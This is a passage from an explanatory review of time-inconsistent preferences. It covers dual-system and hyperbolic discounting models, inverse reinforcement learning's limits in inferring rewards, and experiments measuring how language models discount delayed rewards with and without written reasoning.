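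Other experiments give conflicting results about the behavior. *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* cites work by Keren and Roelofsma in which 82% of people took the sooner reward when it was immediate, but only 37% of a separate group did when it was 26 weeks away. Making both rewards uncertain greatly reduced the difference, which suggests that immediate rewards appeal partly because they are certain. The paper also notes that several well-known experiments, including Kirby and Herrnstein's, could detect reversals only in the expected direction. If people's choices are somewhat random, such designs will count some of the noise as reversals.

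### Do people who plan more wait longer?

If the slow system both plans and is patient, people who rely on it more should discount future rewards less. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017) tested this in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*. In their study, 168 people made a standard set of choices between hypothetical money now and more money later, and also did the two-step task, which measures how much a person plans.

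In the two-step task, a person first chooses between two images, A and B. Image A usually leads to one pair of new images and B to another, but sometimes each leads to the other's pair. The person then picks an image from the pair that appears and may get a reward. The chances of a reward drift over time, so the person has to keep learning.

The unusual trials are the informative ones. Suppose someone chooses A, ends up by chance at the pair that normally follows B, and gets a reward there. A person who relies on stored values will tend to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A person who plans will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to that pair. Most people's choices show a mixture of both.

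Solway and colleagues analyzed their data in 24 ways, using eight combinations of statistical models on each of two groups and on both groups together. They found no relationship in any of these analyses between discounting and planning, or between discounting and reliance on stored values. Some people in the first group did the two tasks almost two years apart, which might have hidden a relationship. But the second group did both tasks on the same day, and the analyses of that group found no relationship either.

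In *The relationship between intertemporal choice and following the path of least resistance*, Shenhav, Rand and Greene (2017) found that people who discounted more steeply were also less reflective in their choices, preferences and beliefs, across several large samples. This is closer to the usual picture of fast and slow systems, but reflection isn't the same as planning. A person can think carefully about a question without predicting the consequences of a series of actions.

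A third possibility is that a discount rate combines a general leaning toward one kind of reward with the effect of considering the options. Response times can help separate the two, since the leaning is present before the options appear. In a sample of 32 people, planning in the two-step task correlated with the effect of considering the options (at about 0.33), but not with the leaning or the discount rate itself. A correlation of that size could easily be chance in such a small sample.

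Experiments that interfere with the brain are also inconclusive. Solway and colleagues review evidence that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, increases both planning and discounting. Disrupting the right lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses made people plan less. It also made them more patient in one experiment, but had no effect on patience in another. But people with some addictions tend to plan less and discount more.

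A planner also need not be patient. As Solway and colleagues point out, someone who simulates the future in detail may find it bleak or uncertain and sensibly take money now rather than later. The two-step task is a limited measure of planning too. It involves looking only one stage ahead, so it may be a poor guide to how a person thinks about a reward six months away.

### Between stored values and full planning

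The boundary between the fast and slow systems is not sharp, because several methods fall between reacting and planning. AlphaZero, for example, searches a few steps ahead and uses stored values for everything later. Another method, called a successor representation, stores predictions of where the agent will go.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's dock is three steps from the crumbs in the hallway and six steps from the bedroom carpet, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. For each route, the vacuum stores a discount weight for each place, which is larger the sooner it will get there. The weight is 0.95³ = 0.857 for the crumbs on the hallway route and 0.95⁶ = 0.735 for the carpet on the bedroom route. The vacuum chooses a route by multiplying each weight by the current reward. If the crumbs are worth 10 and the carpet 15, it compares 8.57 with 11.03 and sets out for the bedroom.

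If the owner cleans part of the carpet and the vacuum learns that only 11 is left, it immediately recalculates the bedroom route's value as 8.09 and goes to the hallway instead. A vacuum that had stored only the final value, 11.03, would keep going to the bedroom until repeatedly getting smaller rewards than expected brought that value down. But if someone blocks the bedroom door, the first vacuum's stored weight of 0.735 is wrong, and it has to learn a new one from experience.

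The table shows how each method responds when the agent gets correct information about a change but has no time to relearn.

| Method | Adjusts to a changed reward | Adjusts to a blocked route |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | No | No |
| Stored predictions of future states | Yes | No |
| Short search, then stored values | Only within the search | Only within the search |
| Full planning | Yes | Yes |

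How quickly the agent adjusts to changed rewards doesn't determine how patient it is. If the vacuum had learned its predictions with γ = 0.5, the weights would be 0.125 and 0.016, and it would choose the crumbs by 1.25 to 0.23, but it would still adjust as quickly as before. A designer can combine flexibility and patience in any way.

A short search can also make an agent look impatient. Suppose the owner has cleaned the whole carpet, and the vacuum searches two steps ahead and relies on old stored values beyond that. It sets out for the bedroom as usual, detects from two steps away that there is nothing to collect, and goes back for the crumbs. The vacuum has corrected a mistaken plan, but an observer who didn't know the carpet was clean might conclude that it had given in to temptation.

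Another controller, the Pavlovian one, fits neither category. It produces inborn reactions to rewards and to signals of reward, such as automatically approaching them. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest this automatic approach as a cause of preference reversals. For example, a planner with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 values a reward of 15 three steps away at 12.86. If the Pavlovian reaction adds more than 2.86 to the value of an immediate reward of 10, the agent takes the 10. When both rewards are still distant, the reaction adds nothing, and the agent prefers the 15.

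The vacuum in the hallway is closer to this than to an impatient policy. Its fast policy doesn't weigh the crumbs against anything, although we can describe its circling as acting with a low discount factor.

We could tell a reflex from a policy that discounts future rewards by making the later reward bigger and closer. A policy with γ = 0.5 would pass up an immediate 10 for a reward of 25 one step later, which has a discounted value of 12.5. The reflex would still stop for the 10. Covering the dust sensor would remove the reflex but wouldn't affect a policy that already had the crumbs' locations.

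### Impatience from poor foresight

The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that an agent could look impatient without discounting future rewards. Their agent has to estimate those rewards by imagining them, and its estimates get less accurate the further away they are.

A sensible agent doesn't take an unreliable estimate at face value. It moves the estimate toward what is typical, and the less reliable the estimate, the further it moves it. Suppose rewards have an average of μ and a variance of V, and the error in a forecast t steps ahead has a variance of Nt. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate after a forecast of s is

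μ + (s − μ) / (1 + kt), where k = N/V

Forecast errors average out over many choices, so the agent behaves on average as if a reward of size r were worth μ + (r − μ)/(1 + kt). If the typical reward μ is zero, this reduces to the hyperbola r/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the agent would on average value an immediate reward of 10 at 10 and a reward of 15 three steps later at 3.75, like the hyperbolic discounter in the first example.

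Here, the impatience comes from the part of the agent that looks ahead, and no second system is involved. If the agent took its forecasts at face value, it would make more random choices but wouldn't discount on average.

Adding ten steps to both delays makes this agent favor the 15, so it fails the same-day version of the common-delay test. But if it later switches to the 10, it does so because a forecast made closer to the rewards has given it new information. Unlike an agent that foresees a true reversal, it has no reason to precommit. It expects its later forecasts to be better, so it prefers to keep its options open.

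Noisy foresight makes another prediction when the average reward, μ, isn't zero. If μ is 8 and k is 1, the agent values a poor reward of 4 at 4 when it is immediate but at 7 when it is three steps away, because the distant forecast moves toward the average. The agent therefore prefers to get the poor reward later. Ordinary discounting never makes an agent prefer to delay a positive reward.

Some human evidence fits the idea that better foresight brings patience. Solway and colleagues cite several experiments in which people discounted less after being told to think about the future. Hakimi and Hare scanned people while they imagined receiving a reward such as food or drink. Those with a stronger response in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex discounted delayed money less in a separate task. Solway and colleagues found no relationship between planning and patience, perhaps partly because someone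 can plan often and still imagine distant rewards poorly.

### Thinking as something the policy does

In AlphaZero, the search is a separate program that uses the fast policy to suggest moves. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, describe an agent with no separate planner. They started from language models that learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning, but their account is more general.

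The agent has a thought state as well as its ordinary state. At each step it takes either an ordinary action, which can change the world and earn a reward, or a thought action, which changes only the thought state and earns no reward. A single policy chooses both kinds of action. Planning is therefore the same policy running for longer before it takes an ordinary action.

Thinking takes time, so it delays every later reward. If the agent thinks for n steps and then acts, the result is worth γⁿ times what it would have been worth to act that way immediately. Hanna and Corrado conclude that the best possible policy never thinks, because it already does what thinking would have led to. (They assume that rewards are never negative. Otherwise, the agent might think forever to put off something bad.)

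Thinking is useful only while the policy is imperfect. When training updates the policy, it selects a thought action if

γ × (value after the thought) > value of the best ordinary action

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions, a reward at the right-hand end and γ = 0.9. The agent has two thought states and can switch between them with a thought action. Under its initial policy, it walks left in one state and right in the other. If it stayed in the state where it walks left, it would never reach the reward.

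After one round of training, the agent has learned to switch thought states and then walk right. Switching first reduces the reward's value by a tenth, but without it the agent would get nothing. After four rounds, the agent walks right without thinking when it is near the reward, but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it never thinks. In effect, each thought had substituted for a round of training that the agent hadn't yet had.

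Midway through training, the agent deliberates when it is far from the reward and acts immediately when it is near it, as a dual-system agent would. But its preferences don't reverse, because it walks to the same reward in both cases and uses the same discount factor throughout.

The time spent thinking can still make an agent choose the smaller reward. Suppose γ = 0.95, and the agent can take an immediate 10 without thinking, but must think for five steps to work out how to get a reward of 15 three steps later. The 15 is worth 15 × 0.95⁸ = 9.95, so the agent takes the 10. If it needed to think for only four steps, the 15 would be worth 10.48 and the agent would wait. This is not a reversal either, because adding the same delay to both options shrinks both values by the same factor.

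The result depends on how long a thought takes. Hanna and Corrado suggest that if the agent can have k thoughts in the time of one ordinary action, each thought should discount later rewards by a factor of γ^(1/k) instead of γ. With ten thoughts per action, five thoughts would reduce the discounted value of the reward of 15 from 12.86 to 12.53, and the agent would wait.

The agent's choice can also depend on whether the world stands still while the agent thinks. Hanna and Corrado assume that it does, but they mention an alternative in which the agent can think and act at the same time. In that case, an agent that started walking toward the 10 from five steps away could finish thinking before it arrived and would choose the 15, while one that started next to the 10 would take it. An experimenter who restarted the agent for every trial would see the pattern of a preference reversal, even though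 an agent that started far away would carry out its plan as long as it remembered its thoughts.

An agent with a single policy can still be inconsistent. Each thought state can bring out a different pattern of behavior, and earlier training may have made some of those patterns more short-sighted than others. If the agent tends to think when a reward is distant but not when it is close, this could cause a reversal like the ones in a handover between planner and policy. Because the agent has no separate planner to run alone, an experimenter has to vary how long the agent thinks.

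### When a two-system model is still useful

Many people and animals discount roughly along a curve made of two exponentials. A two-system model can therefore predict choices well even if the agent has only one system, and it is simpler to work with than a detailed account of the brain. It becomes risky when someone uses it to decide how to *change* an agent's behavior, because each possible cause calls for a different change:

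| Why the agent takes the nearby reward | Change that should make it wait |
|---|---|
| Its two parts have different discount factors | Give both the planner's discount factor |
| It restarts a single hyperbolic curve at every step | Keep the weights it started with |
| The reward triggers a reflex | Hide the trigger or switch off the reflex |
| Its forecasts get worse with distance | Improve the forecasts |
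| Working out how to get the later reward takes too long | Let it think before the choice begins |

A model with a patient planner and an impatient fast policy correctly predicts that the vacuum cleaner will plan to clean the bedroom but stop at the crumbs. Retraining the fast policy with a higher discount factor, the fix implied by this model, wouldn't help because the dust sensor would still make the vacuum circle. The owner would do better to switch the sensor off until the vacuum reaches the bedroom.

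## Which preferences count as the agent's goal

Switching off the vacuum cleaner's dust sensor is an improvement only if the vacuum is meant to clean the bedroom. The owner decides what the vacuum is for. A person who plans to diet and then eats a donut has no owner to decide their goal, and a trained agent may have picked up goals that its designers never specified. In both cases, an observer has to infer the goal from behavior, which is hard when the agent reverses its preferences.

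### The planner's preferences

One answer is that the planner's preferences are the true ones, because the planner looks ahead and people often endorse its preferences afterward. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking.

Peysakhovich adds a practical argument. System 2 has the same reward function on every date, so a dual-system model can show unambiguously whether an intervention makes a person better off. With a hyperbolic discounter, we would first have to ask which period's self we care about. But he notes that this works only if we assume that system 2's utility is the person's own. If we assumed it was system 1's utility instead, the same model would imply just as unambiguously that dieting made the person worse off.

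*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects to a similar practice in economics. When someone's choices are inconsistent, economists often treat some of them as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly. The paper argues that these economists picture the person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how that agent thinks.

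They also point out that you can't tell from an inconsistency which choice is the mistake. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack for a set time a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier than after lunch. The time of day is a poor reason to choose differently, but that doesn't make an apple the right choice. Favoring the choice made in advance doesn't help either, since everyone chose a week ahead.

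Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when a household pays more than necessary for the same energy. A vacuum cleaner that its owner judges by grams of dust can make such mistakes too. Many artificial agents also contain a planner that we can run on its own, so we don't have to imagine an inner agent. But this doesn't give the planner special authority. The greenhouse's planner, for instance, performed worse than its fast policy.

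### Every moment's preferences

Another answer is that the agent's preferences at each moment count equally, since there is no obvious reason to favor one moment over the others. But the result depends on how we combine the preferences and when we start counting. The hyperbolic agent in the first example switches from the 15 to the 10 when the 10 is five steps away. If we start counting 20 steps before the 10, the agent prefers to wait at 15 moments and prefers the 10 at five. If we start eight steps before, it prefers to wait at only three moments and still prefers the 10 at five. If we add up the discounted values over the longer period instead of counting moments, the total also favors the 10, because the values are largest when the rewards are close.

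Without a way to combine these preferences, there may be no best policy. Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* with an agent that can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for a reward of −16 and receive a reward of 30 one step later. It can go home at any point before exercising. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

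| Type of agent | What it does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps its first preferences | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys the membership and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home immediately | 0 |

The resolute agent does best as judged by its initial preferences, but at the gym it acts against its current ones. Skalse and Abate treat all three types as reasonable extensions of the idea of an optimal policy. With exponential discounting, all three would act the same way.

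### Whatever the behavior maximizes

We could also say that the agent's goal is whatever its combined behavior maximizes. This avoids having to decide which part or moment is authentic, and it helps to predict what the agent will do. But the resulting goal can depend on distance. In Peysakhovich's grid world, where system 1 has five times the weight of system 2, the combined value of a donut d moves away is

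5 × 0.6^d − 0.99^d

This value is 0.11 at three moves and −0.31 at four. If the agent had to make a binding choice between the donut and nothing, it would choose the donut from three moves away and nothing from four moves away.

The behavior may also fail to maximize anything the agent cares about. The naive agent at the gym carries out the plan it originally ranked worst. We could invent a reward function that makes this plan optimal, such as one that rewards buying memberships, but then we could never say that the agent had failed.

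### Inferring rewards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its actions. The observer starts with a behavioral model, which describes how the agent would act under each possible reward function. In a common model, the agent discounts exponentially and picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value under that discounting. The larger β is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action. The observer then looks for the rewards that make the agent's actual choices most likely.

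*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell, who originated inverse reinforcement learning, wanted to model how people and animals learn and to find reward functions for artificial agents. An assistant that tries to give people what they want needs to infer their real rewards, whereas a robot that only has to imitate someone can use inferred rewards that differ from that person's real ones.

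This method can go wrong when an agent's preferences reverse. Suppose an observer assumes that the hyperbolic agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.95, and knows that the smaller reward is 10 but not that the larger one is 15. When the agent takes an immediate 10, the observer concludes that the later reward is less than 10/0.95³, or about 11.66. When the agent chooses to wait with ten steps added to both delays, the observer concludes that the later reward is more than 11.66. No reward fits both choices, so the observer has to dismiss one of them as random error.

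Peysakhovich tested this problem in the grid world with the donut and the kale. He simulated agents whose system 1 was either naive or sophisticated about what system 2 would do, and sampled 50 trajectories from each starting square. He then fitted three behavioral models to the data: a rational agent and the two dual-system agents. He gave the models the true discount factors, so that wrong discount factors could not cause any errors. The table shows the results, averaged over 16 repetitions.

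| Model fitted | Data from agents with a naive system 1 | Data from agents with a sophisticated system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | The agent likes donuts | The agent likes donuts |
| Naive system 1 | Only system 1 likes donuts (correct) | Wrong preferences |
| Sophisticated system 1 | Correct order of preferences | Only system 1 likes donuts (correct) |

An agent that starts close to the donut eats it, so the rational model infers that the agent likes donuts. An assistant that relied on this model would offer the person a donut instead of nothing. That is a mistake if system 2's rewards are the person's goal. But if the goal is whatever the combined behavior maximizes, the assistant is right whenever the donut is within three moves.

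The experiment also favored the dual-system models, since Peysakhovich used them to generate the data. It shows that an observer with the right model can recover the rewards, but it didn't test whether people fit either model. Even with the right model, methods that improved the answer a little at a time got stuck on poor solutions, so he used a broader search.

### Allowing for naivety and false beliefs

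Evans and colleagues use an agent's actions to infer what type of agent it is. They consider many possible agents, which differ in their rewards, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, how steeply they discount, how randomly they choose, and whether they are time-consistent, naive or sophisticated. They then use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is.

When Alice sets out for the vegetarian café but stops for donuts, the method infers that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

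In another example, an agent eats donuts on two trips and goes to the café on one, taking the route that avoids temptation. The method gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café trip as random error.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) thought the agent preferred the café. That result is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it suggests that many people don't simply count choices.

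Context also affected how people explained a single trip. In one experiment, 120 people first saw the agent go to the café twice. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation, whether the agent gave in to it like Alice or avoided it like Beth. Another 71 people saw no earlier trips and didn't know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. For both this group and the method, false beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than time inconsistency. Time inconsistency explains such paths only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

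These comparisons show that the method's inferences are somewhat like people's, but people may be wrong about what others want. Evans and colleagues consider it a priority to find a better standard.

Their approach defines the agent's preferences as its rewards before discounting, which is also a choice about which preferences count. A hyperbolic agent's ranking of its options gets closer to the undiscounted ranking the further away the options are, so this definition in effect favors the preferences the agent has when it chooses far in advance.

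### What no amount of data can settle

Even unlimited observations may not reveal an agent's rewards. Many combinations of rewards and planning methods produce the same behavior, so the observer has to assume something about how the agent plans (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*). Skalse and Abate prove that some ambiguity about the rewards remains even if the observer knows the agent's discount curve, how random its choices are, and whether it is naive or sophisticated.

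The agent's choices depend only on the differences in value between its available actions. If all the actions in a state become more valuable by the same amount, the agent behaves as before. Skalse and Abate show that for any set of such changes, some reward function produces it.

Suppose an agent with k = 1 can either take a reward of 10 and stop, or continue. Continuing gives one reward immediately and another a step later, with no further choices. The table compares two illustrative pairs of rewards for continuing.

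| Rewards for continuing | Value to the agent (weights 1 and 1/2) | Value to a patient agent (weights 1 and 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 now, 16 later | 8 | 15.2 |
| 8 now, 0 later | 8 | 8 |

In both cases the agent usually takes the 10 and makes random errors equally often, so an observer could watch it forever without learning which rewards it has. But a more patient agent with the same rewards would continue in the first case and stop in the second. The observer can therefore predict the agent's behavior perfectly and still not know what the more patient agent would choose.

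Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If two discount curves lose different fractions of their weight in the first step, then for any reward function there is another that produces the same behavior under one curve but different behavior under the other. This holds in any environment that ends within a fixed number of steps, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes in at least one state. If the curves differ only at later steps, the problem arises in some environments but not necessarily all.

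Observing the agent in a second environment can help. If we delay both options in the example by one step, the 10 is worth 5 to the agent. Continuing is worth 16/3 = 5.33 in the first case and 8/2 = 4 in the second, so the agent's choice now reveals which rewards it has. This uses the common-delay test for a different purpose, and it works only if the rewards are the same in both environments. Another solution is to make an assumption about the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a result that identifies the rewards exactly if the observer knows a policy whose expected immediate reward is zero in every state.

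Economists who study everyday choices can rarely run a common-delay test, so they often rely on variables that affect a person's future prospects but not their immediate rewards. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) analyzes this approach for sophisticated agents with quasi-hyperbolic preferences. The discount factors can usually be identified in principle but are hard to estimate precisely, because these variables don't capture preference reversals well.

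Better predictions don't remove the ambiguity either. Kim and colleagues modeled people as having one set of rewards but looking further ahead in some situations than in others. They fitted the model to data from 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and 47 in a driving task. It predicted 64.7% of actions correctly in the road-crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method, and 71.8% in the driving task, compared with 62.9%. These results support the idea that people's foresight varies, but a different combination of rewards and foresight might predict their actions equally well.

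The agent may also still be learning, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that it already acts almost optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that starts out acting poorly and improves. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the agent's rewards and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

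### When an exponential model is good enough

An observer who already knows the goal may not need an accurate model of the person's discounting. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that helps a hyperbolic discounter reach a distant goal instead of settling for a nearby distraction. For example, an app might make someone temporarily more patient by reminding them that physical therapy will let them return to a favorite sport. Moore and colleagues treat a missed reminder as worse than an unnecessary one.

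They recommend modeling the person as an exponential discounter with

γ = 1 / (1 + k)

This repeats the hyperbola's first and steepest drop at every step. The model therefore discounts at least as steeply as the person at any distance, so it predicts every lapse. In the choice between 10 and 15 with k = 1, the model has γ = 0.5 and predicts that the person will always take the 10. As a result, the system intervenes when it needs to, but also when the 10 is more than five steps away and the person would have waited for the 15 anyway.

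The proof assumes that actions have deterministic results, that the person chooses without random error, and that there are no penalties along the way. The system must also assume that a reminder removes the person's discounting entirely. An older approximation, γ = e^(−k), never misses a needed reminder either, but it causes more unnecessary ones because it discounts the future more heavily (γ is 0.37 instead of 0.5 when k = 1).

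Moore and colleagues then relaxed some of these assumptions in 1,000 small random environments with simulated people. When the system had to learn where each action led, the exponential model with γ = 1/(1 + k) did better than a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic model estimated people's values more accurately, but its errors caused more missed reminders. When the system already knew where each action led, the hyperbolic model performed as well as a system with perfect knowledge of the person. The exponential model is therefore most useful in an unfamiliar environment. Its advantage over a system that learned the discount factor from data was greatest when the goal was close.

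These simulations leave out preference reversals, and the designers told the system which outcome was the goal. Moore and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen exponential model would also work for inferring rewards. Their recommended discount factor could lead to badly wrong inferences. If an observer who assumed γ = 0.5 saw the hyperbolic agent choose, from ten steps away, to wait for the reward of 15, the observer would conclude that the later reward was worth more than 10/0.5³ = 80.

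## Language models that answer with and without deliberation

An observer can ask a language model to make the same choice twice, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. The immediate answer resembles the output of a fast policy, while the reasoned answer resembles planning, because the model can compare the options before choosing. If a model's immediate answers favor sooner rewards more strongly than its reasoned ones do, a system that reasons about distant choices but answers urgent ones immediately could reverse its preferences.

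Language models only partly resemble agents that pair a fast policy with a slower planner. A single network generates both the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning is closer to the thought actions of one policy than to AlphaZero's separate search. The reasoning may also have little effect on the choice that follows it.

### Discount rates from a questionnaire

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how steeply people discount future rewards. Each item offers a smaller sum today or a larger sum later, such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. The answers give an estimate of k in the hyperbolic formula r/(1 + kD), which is the present value of a reward r delayed by D days.

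| Who answered | Estimated k per day |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 each |
| People without an addiction | 0.013 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 |

The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters. $100 in a month is worth about $72 today with a k of 0.013 and about $95 with a k of 0.0016. By this measure, the models are several times more patient than people.

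A second method gave a very different result. For each question, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the immediate sum fixed and varied the later one, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find the flip point at which the model changed its choice. They did this both for direct answers and for answers after written reasoning:

| Model and type of answer | Questions with a flip point | Mean k | Median k |
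|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct | 26 of 27 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoned | 10 of 27 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 8 of 27 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoned | 12 of 27 | 0.086 | 0.046 |

These means are three to seven times the human figure, so the same models now look *less* patient than people.

Reasoning seems to have made the smaller, 4B model more impatient, even though it appears to lower the model's mean k. The mean leaves out questions without a flip point, and reasoning raised the number of those from one to 17. On these questions, the model typically kept choosing the money today however large the later amount became. For example, it took $31 today over $620 in seven days, which implies a k of at least 2.7, about 200 times the human figure.

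Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as present bias. However, every question offers money today, so the answers can't distinguish present bias from impatience about any delay, whether it starts now or later.

The 8B model's default mean k hardly changed with reasoning. But when the researchers told it to answer as a heroin user and let it reason, it was unusually patient, choosing the later sum on 22 of the 27 original questions and often writing about recovery and self-control. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 instead of taking the same $54 immediately, which no discount curve that falls with delay allows. The model was probably imitating stories about recovering addicts. Its answers didn't match the behavior of people addicted to heroin, who discount more steeply than others.

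The reasoning didn't always match the answer, either. Playing the same role, the 4B model generated reasoning in favor of taking $14 today and then answered "later". When the choice was between $47 today and $924 in 160 days, its reasoning supported the $47, and it chose that. When the later sum was $925, it generated almost the same reasoning but chose to wait. An experimenter who attributes every answer to the reasoning written before it would therefore include some answers that contradict that reasoning.

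### Patience without reasoning

A direct answer can take delay into account. Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined activity inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the 4B model that always answers without a separate thinking stage. When a question stated a deadline, the numbers passed between the network's layers encoded roughly how far away the deadline was, in order from seconds to centuries. Just before the model began its reply, this graded information became a binary signal for either the short-term or the long-term option.

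They also changed the model's patience without more deliberation, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers at one of its layers. This raised the model's odds of favoring long-term completions over short-term ones to about 3.4 times their usual level, and reversing the pattern shifted the odds the other way. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and stronger versions of the pattern made the model's writing worse. But if the result holds up, a designer could make the fast mode as patient as the slow one, or more so.

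The clearest comparison of the two modes comes from a test with larger sums, which offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. With no deadline in the question, the original Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option 97% of the time with thinking on and 99% with it off. The modes agreed, but both rates were so close to 100% that the test could have missed a moderate difference in patience.

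The questionnaire's discount rates also predict the choices in this test poorly. With k = 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so the 4B model should have taken the $20,000. Yet the versions for which the paper gives a breakdown chose the $100,000 at least 94% of the time. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and the same tendency in the models could explain part of the gap, but a single k would still not describe them.

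### Deadlines and the order of the options

In other versions of the investment question, the result had to arrive by a deadline. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so a sensible agent would take it.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year option about half the time because it almost always chose whichever option came first. With a two-year deadline, it changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the order. The size of the later reward made almost no difference.

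When answering directly, the original Qwen3-4B usually erred by waiting too long. It chose the reward that would arrive after the deadline 82% of the time with a two-year deadline and 92% of the time with a five-year one.

Of the 30 models tested, only large commercial ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, made the right choice at least 95% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did so by following a crude rule of choosing the short-term option for any deadline under ten years. But the larger reward always arrived in exactly ten years, so an agent that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. Moving the larger reward to year four would help separate the two explanations, because a model with a fixed ten-year rule would still reject it when the deadline was five years away.

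The order of the options matters in any common-delay test on a language model. Suppose an experimenter lists the smaller reward first when it is near and second when it is far off. A model that always picks the first option would appear to reverse its preference even though the delays did not affect its choices.

### Thinking and rational choice

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thinking makes models more rational. Models met four standard conditions for expected utility, including having no circular preferences, more often when they wrote out their reasoning first. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B also came close to choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff.

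These tests cover choices made at one moment. An agent can pass them all and still abandon its plans, so choices over time needed a separate test.

For that test, the models chose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones. Tak and colleagues summarized the answers with a formula for the probability of choosing the later sum:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × interval + b₂ × premium)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The interval is the number of days between the two payments, and the premium is the difference between the payments divided by the smaller one. For an agent that discounts, a longer interval should make waiting less attractive and a higher premium should make it more attractive.

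Most of the models, including several that reasoned first, showed no such pattern. Thinking improved Qwen3-4B's choices between gambles, but the fitted curve for the model with thinking implied that it needed *less* compensation for a longer wait, which is not a sensible way to value time.

Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. The premium at which it chose the later reward rose with the length of the wait, both with and without thinking. Turning thinking on changed that premium, so the two modes implied different discount schedules. A handover between them could therefore cause a reversal, but only if the two modes rank a pair of rewards differently.

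Tak and colleagues' questions contain the material for a common-delay test. Some offered payments 0 and 14 days away, others 14 and 28 days away, and others 28 and 42 days away, all with the same pairs of sums. One pair was $20 and $25. The table shows how a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.02 per day would choose:

| Days until each payment | Value of $20 / value of $25 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 14 | 20.00 / 19.53 | $20 |
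| 14 and 28 | 15.63 / 16.03 | $25 |
| 28 and 42 | 12.82 / 13.59 | $25 |

This agent reverses its preference. But the interval is 14 days and the premium 25% in every row, so the fitted formula gives all three choices the same probability. Averaging would hide any reversal in the models' answers. Analyzing the three sets of questions separately for each mode could reveal a reversal without a new experiment. The wording is a small obstacle, because the questions gave delayed sooner payments in days and the matching later payments in weeks.

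### Instructions to be patient

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models lists of eight choices between a sooner payment and a later one. Each model reported the first question at which it would switch to the later payment, and the researchers used this answer to estimate a discount factor. They then repeated the task after telling the model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented.

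The discount factor could differ by at most 0.33 between the two instructions, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, the two models that the researchers classified as reasoning models, came close to that difference. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future.

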